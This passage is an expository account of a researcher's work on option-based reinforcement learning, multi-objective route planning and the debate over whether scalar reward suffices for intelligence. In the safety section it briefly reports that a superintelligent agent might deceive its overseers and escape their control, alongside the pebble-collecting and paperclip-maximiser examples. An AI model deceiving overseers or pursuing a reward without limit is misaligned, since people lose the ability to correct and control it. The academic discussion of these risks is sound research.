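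It was not enough when the arm had to move an object. If the gripper never touches the object, the object stays where it was, and pretending that this was the goal teaches the arm nothing about grasping. Romio and colleagues therefore add a second pretence, that the object had been where the gripper went. The reward becomes

r = C · r_object + (1 − C) · r_goal

where r_object rewards the gripper for reaching the object, r_goal rewards the object for reaching its target, and C, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. In the published abstract, Romio, Melchiades and colleagues (2026) report success rates of up to 90% on such tasks, compared with less than 11% without the second pretence. This is a large gain for agents that learn options. But the paper also notes that ordinary hindsight replay already handles these tasks for agents that don't use options, so it does not show that options are the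 better way to move objects.

### Shortest paths with several costs

Ramos also worked with Juarez Machado da Silva and Jorge Barbosa, both of the same graduate program, on finding routes when travel time is not the only criterion. This is a search problem that involves no learning. dblp lists three papers by them, from 2022, 2023 and 2025.

With one cost, the shortest path is the one with the lowest total. With several, there may be no single winner. As Hernández, Yeoh and Baier (2023) define it, one path dominates another if it is no worse on any cost and better on at least one. Consider four routes:

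| Route | Minutes | Toll in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 6 |
| B | 35 | 4 |
| C | 45 | 0 |
| D | 40 | 5 |

B dominates D because it is both faster and cheaper. None of the remaining three dominates another, so a planner has to keep them all until someone decides how much time is worth.

The number of undominated routes can grow very quickly as trips get longer. Suppose a trip has ten stretches, and the driver can pay to save time on each: 1 dollar for 1 minute on the first, 2 dollars for 2 minutes on the second, 4 dollars for 4 minutes on the third, and so on, doubling each time. These choices combine in 1,024 ways, each with a different total price. A cheaper combination is always slower, so all 1,024 are undominated. With twenty stretches, there are more than a million.

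Road networks also change. When an accident slows one road, many of the routes already found are still good, so recalculating them all wastes time. The 2022 paper introduced an algorithm that updates the routes from a single starting point. *An efficient all-pairs approach for multi-objective dynamic shortest path problems* (Juarez Machado da Silva, Ramos and Barbosa, 2025) extended the work to routes between every pair of points.

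The 2025 algorithm combines two existing techniques. A label-correcting method keeps a provisional best cost for each point and revises it whenever it finds a better path. Optimistic Linear Support gives each kind of cost a weight, adds the weighted costs together and solves the resulting ordinary shortest-path problem. It then tries new weights, starting with those that could improve most on the results so far. The combined algorithm avoids repeating many calculations when the network changes, and in tests it was more than 3.22 times as fast as the algorithms it was compared with.

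Optimistic Linear Support by itself would miss some undominated routes. In the table above, B is better than C only if a minute is worth more than 40 cents, and better than A only if a minute is worth less than about 13 cents, so no weighting makes B the best route. But B is the only choice for a driver who has 4 dollars and must arrive within 40 minutes. Whether the full algorithm finds such routes depends on what the label-correcting part adds.

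### Applied machine learning

Since 2020, most of Ramos's papers have applied machine learning or optimisation to a wide range of problems outside his work on reinforcement learning and routes. The dblp record of 28 January 2026 lists 43 journal and conference papers from this period. Judging by their titles, ten concern reinforcement learning, half of them from the international collaboration on multi-objective rewards, and three are the shortest-path papers. About a third of the other 30 concern health. One of the 30, from 2024, uses a neural network to suggest reports on chest X-rays. Another reduces gender bias in Google Translate's output and adds genderless translations, and a third ranks security weaknesses in data centres so that staff know which to fix first. Much of this work comes from collaboration within the program. Cristiano André da Costa, a Unisinos professor who works on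 medical computing, co-authored twelve of the 30. Ramos is first author of only two of the 43, both tolling papers from 2020.

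## The multi-objective collaboration and the case against scalar reward

Since 2021 Ramos has co-written three papers on agents that pursue several objectives at once. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2022) introduces the field to people who know only single-objective methods. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022; preprint 2021) replies to four prominent researchers who had argued that maximising a single number could produce general intelligence. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) applies the group's methods to problems with one objective.

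Seven people co-wrote all three papers with Ramos. The 2024 paper lists Diederik Roijers and Roxana Rădulescu, Ramos's co-author from Brussels, at VUB. Peter Vamplew was at Federation University Australia, Richard Dazeley at Deakin University in Australia, Patrick Mannion at the University of Galway, and Johan Källström at Linköping University in Sweden. Conor Hayes had moved from Galway to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States.

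Ramos is fourth of twelve authors on the reply, ninth of twelve on the 2024 paper and fifteenth of eighteen on the guide, where the names around his are in alphabetical order. The only paper dblp lists under his name alone is the 2017 doctoral consortium paper on route choice, so his publications don't show which of the arguments below are his.

### Vector rewards and utility functions

An agent in multi-objective reinforcement learning receives a vector reward, which has a separate number for each objective, instead of a single number, or scalar reward. Hayes and colleagues give the example of managing a reservoir to supply farmers, prevent floods and generate electricity, where doing better at one often means doing worse at another. The agent adds up the rewards for each objective separately, so every policy has a list of scores.

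Two lists may have no clear winner. To choose, the agent needs a utility function, a rule that turns a list of scores into one measure of how good the result is for a particular user. The simplest is a weighted sum. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two objectives:

| Policy | Weighted sum, equal weights | Worse of the two scores | Product of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
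| (10, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| (0, 10) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10), utility of the average scores | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Same coin toss, average utility of the outcomes | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Maximizing a weighted sum never selects (4, 4). If the first objective has weight w and the second 1 − w, then (10, 0) is worth 10w and (0, 10) is worth 10(1 − w). One of these is always at least 5, while (4, 4) is always worth 4. But a user who cares about the worse score prefers (4, 4) to either extreme.

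The coin toss shows why it matters whether the agent applies the utility function before or after averaging. Its average scores are (5, 5), with a product of 25, but every run scores zero on one objective and so has a product of 0. The policy (4, 4) has a product of 16 either way. Hayes and colleagues call the utility of the averages "scalarised expected returns" and the average utility of the outcomes "expected scalarised returns". A commuter with a flexible employer can go by the averages, because early days make up for late ones, but one who pays a fine for every late arrival needs each trip to go well.

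The coin toss also weakens the case against weighted sums. Weighted sums find both extremes, and if only averages matter, mixing the extremes beats (4, 4) on both objectives. More generally, if random choice is also acceptable, mixtures of policies that are best under some weighting are enough for any utility function that rises with every score. So (4, 4) is worth finding only if each outcome counts or random choice is unacceptable. Random choice is often unacceptable. Hayes and colleagues point out that patients would object to a random choice of medicine, and that a dam policy with some chance of emptying the reservoir would be catastrophic for the town below.

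### Why keep the objectives apart

Engineers usually combine the objectives into one reward before training, then adjust the weights until the agent behaves acceptably. Hayes and colleagues object that this is partly guesswork. Doubling the weight on power output, for instance, might not double the output, and an acceptable policy may be far from the best one. They cite work on a wet clutch, which has to engage quickly and smoothly. One team got acceptable results with a single reward, but a later team that compared several utility functions found better policies.

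They also argue that engineers shouldn't be the ones to choose the weights. In the reservoir example, that decision belongs to the local council or government. An agent with vector rewards can learn a set of policies, each best for a different utility function, so that the people responsible can choose among them.

Separate objectives also make it easier to find out what went wrong. If a household robot with a single reward breaks a vase, its owner might learn only that swerving would have lowered the expected value by 3.451. A vector of rewards could show that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5 percentage points. The owner could then ask whether the robot overestimated that risk or gave it too much weight.

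### The claim that reward is enough

The reply is aimed at *Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton. They propose that all the abilities that make up intelligence can be understood as serving the single goal of maximising reward. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead rivals who might steal them. Maximising even a simple reward requires more abilities in a richer environment.

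Silver and colleagues' main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It mastered openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems. They conjecture that a powerful agent learning by trial and error in a sufficiently complex world would develop general intelligence in the same way, but they don't guarantee how quickly this would happen.

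They define reward as a scalar and maintain that one number can represent both weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk. They consider multi-objective learning a specialised case.

Sutton's older reward hypothesis holds that every goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of a single reward. "Reward is enough" makes a different, weaker claim, that the pursuit of some such reward would produce the abilities. Lecture slides from McGill University, apparently from 2025, present the paper even more modestly, as a thought experiment about whether the pursuit of reward could be a single overarching formulation of the problem.

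### The reply

Vamplew and colleagues establish that Silver and colleagues do mean a scalar reward, then argue that a scalar can't represent everything an agent may need to pursue. Weighted sums miss policies like (4, 4). If safety and cost vary continuously, no scalar can represent the preferences of a user who always compares safety first and looks at cost only to break a tie. (A finite list of policies could be numbered from worst to best.) They add that some needs operate on such different time scales that they can't be meaningfully traded off at a single moment, since pain calls for an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours or days.

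Their next argument, about changing preferences, is more convincing because it applies even when a weighted sum describes the user's preferences perfectly. Suppose a self-driving car is trained on one reward that combines travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use. If fuel becomes much more expensive, engineers have to redefine the reward and retrain the car. A car with a vector reward could have learned policies for many different weightings in advance and could switch immediately, but only if someone had listed fuel as a separate objective beforehand.

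They then argue that scalar reward is itself the special case, since a scalar is a vector of length one. A method for vectors therefore also handles scalars, while combining a vector into a scalar loses information.

Vamplew and colleagues accept that a scalar reward could produce several of the abilities that Silver and colleagues list: knowledge, learning, imitation and some use of language. They doubt that it could produce the full range of human language, in which a speaker may want to persuade someone without losing their trust. On social intelligence, they note that games with scalar payoffs always have a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, while games with vector payoffs may have none. These points show that intelligent behaviour involves trade-offs, but Silver and colleagues can agree with that, because the squirrel in their example also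 makes trade-offs, all to avoid hunger.

The biological argument has a similar weakness. Evolution selects only for reproduction, yet it has produced animals with separate drives for food, water, salt and company. Vamplew and colleagues concede that the brain may convert these drives into something like a common scale, but stress that their relative weights change, so that a hungry animal values food more. A single reward could do the same if its size depended on how hungry the animal was.

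Vamplew and colleagues think an agent with one external reward could develop several internal ones, as animals did, but they consider it more practical to build them in. They acknowledge that this practical point is not an objection to the hypothesis, which is theoretical.

The last part of the reply is about safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. To get more pebbles, it learns to use tools, persuade people to help and perhaps found a company. Vamplew and colleagues think this agent closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity to make more paperclips. They conclude that even if a scalar reward were enough for general intelligence, it would not be enough for general intelligence aligned with human interests.

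Vamplew and colleagues want such a system to have explicit objectives for things like safety and ethics, and to hand a decision to a person when it is too uncertain about the right trade-off. Their example is a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. They also propose a review cycle in which the agent learns policies for many utility functions, and people choose one, inspect the results, and then change their choice or add an objective. In an example from the guide, a traffic system keeps a city's overall pollution down, but an inspection finds high levels around a school, so pollution near schools becomes a separate objective. Vamplew and colleagues admit that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers, and that their approach can't guarantee control over one.

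The pebble collector is dangerous because its reward counts only pebbles and never stops growing. A vector reward that left out human welfare would be just as dangerous, and a scalar reward could include a penalty for harm. But a vector gives a better chance of noticing and correcting a bad trade-off. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2022), a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, offers some practical support for this. Ramos did not co-write it. In their experiments on avoiding harmful side effects, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley found that on some problems it took much more time and effort to tune a single-objective agent to behave safely. They also note that the multi-objective approach generally needs more computing power and that its algorithms are less mature.

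### When one number can do the job

If the utility function is known, an engineer can often build it into a single reward. For the user who multiplies the two scores, the agent can keep a running total for each objective and receive the change in their product as its reward at each step. If it earns (4, 0) and then (0, 4), the product stays at 0 and then rises to 16. The rewards are therefore 0 and 16, and their sum is the utility of (4, 4). An agent that maximises this reward will choose (4, 4) over the coin toss. The example therefore shows that weighted sums can fail, but not that scalar rewards fail in general.

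The method's drawbacks are that the agent has to remember its totals and that it earned nothing for the useful first step. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley describe a worse case, in which the user wants as much as possible of one objective provided that another ends above a threshold. The agent can't know whether it has met the condition until the end, so it gets no reward before then.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a scalar reward can express. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. The preferences must meet five conditions:

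- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which of them is better.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** adding the same step t to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that step.

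The first four are the classic conditions of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They ensure that a utility u exists whose average ranks all lotteries correctly, and the change in u can then serve as the reward, as in the product example. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. With the fifth condition, a reward r that depends only on the latest step is enough, and the value of step t followed by history h is

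u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

Bowling and colleagues prove that such a reward exists if, and only if, the preferences meet all five conditions.

The product fails the fifth condition because the value of a point on one objective depends on the total already earned on the other. Adding the running totals to what the agent observes fixes this. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), which Singh and Precup wrote with David Abel and others in the same year as "Reward is enough", had already proved that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward based only on the latest step. One example, which adding memory also fixes, is a task in which an agent must take different actions in two places but it doesn't matter which action goes where.

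Remembering past rewards doesn't help if the user judges the coin toss by its average rewards. Both (10, 0) and (0, 10) have a product of 0, so independence requires a toss between them to be worth 0 too, but this user values it at 5 × 5 = 25. The user who always puts safety first violates continuity, because no saving justifies even a tiny chance of a less safe result. A user who can't rank justice against mercy violates completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a scalar reward can't encode goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values.

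The problem with averages may be smaller than it seems. A commuter who gets (10, 0) and (0, 10) on alternate days for a year averages (5, 5). If the whole year counts as one outcome, its utility is 25, and a scalar reward can express the goal as long as the agent keeps track of the totals for the year. The problem remains for people who care about each person's chances as well as the outcome. A doctor with one dose and two equally sick patients may prefer tossing a coin to choosing either of them, even though only one patient gets the dose either way.

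None of this addresses the argument about changing preferences, because building a utility function into the reward requires knowing the function before training starts.

### A framework for both sides

The 2024 paper extends the multi-objective approach to problems with a scalar reward. Vamplew and colleagues treat the reward as a vector of length one and apply a utility function to it. If the function leaves the reward unchanged, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning. The approach is useful when the function has an adjustable parameter, because the agent can learn a policy for each value and the user can choose one afterwards.

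In their example, a mining company can work as usual or take a risk that might make it break its delivery contracts. Breaking them costs a known penalty p and does unknown harm h to its reputation. To use invented numbers, suppose normal work brings in 100, while the risky plan is equally likely to bring in 200 or 40. If it brings in only 40, the company also breaks its contracts, and p is 20. The risky plan is then worth an average of 110 − h/2, so it is better only if h is below 20. The agent learns both policies and the managers compare the results, so they don't have to give an exact value of h before training.

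Another of their utility functions, −|ω − R|, could restrain the pebble collector. R is the total reward and ω is the amount the user wants, so the agent does best by collecting exactly ω pebbles. Vamplew and colleagues note that changing the reward itself would have the same effect, but that the agent could not then learn policies for several values of ω at once.

With this concession, both sides can accept that a scalar reward works for a fixed, known utility function that meets the conditions. They still disagree about which approach is more general. Vamplew and colleagues call theirs a strict generalisation, and it does cover preferences that no scalar reward can express. Their practical case now rests mostly on flexibility and on who decides, the developer before training or the user after it. The paper reports no experiments showing how large that benefit is.

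### Time and money in the toll papers

A single number seems to be enough in Ramos's own work on tolls, where each driver learns from a weighted sum of travel time and toll. According to the guide, a traveller who can express their preferences as a weighted sum can use conventional methods. The connection is an inference, since the guide cites his 2020 work on tolls among its sources on travel but doesn't make this point.

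It holds only while the driver's preference weight η is known and stays the same. Rosseau and colleagues worry about drivers who can't state η exactly, and the guide recommends learning several policies in that situation. A change in η can also change which route is better. The earlier driver, with an η of 0.1, had costs of 9 on route A and 5 on route B. If money becomes tight and η rises to 0.9, the costs become 1 and 5, so A is now better. A driver who has stored only the old costs has to learn this from new trips, but one who has stored time and tolls separately can calculate it without new trips.
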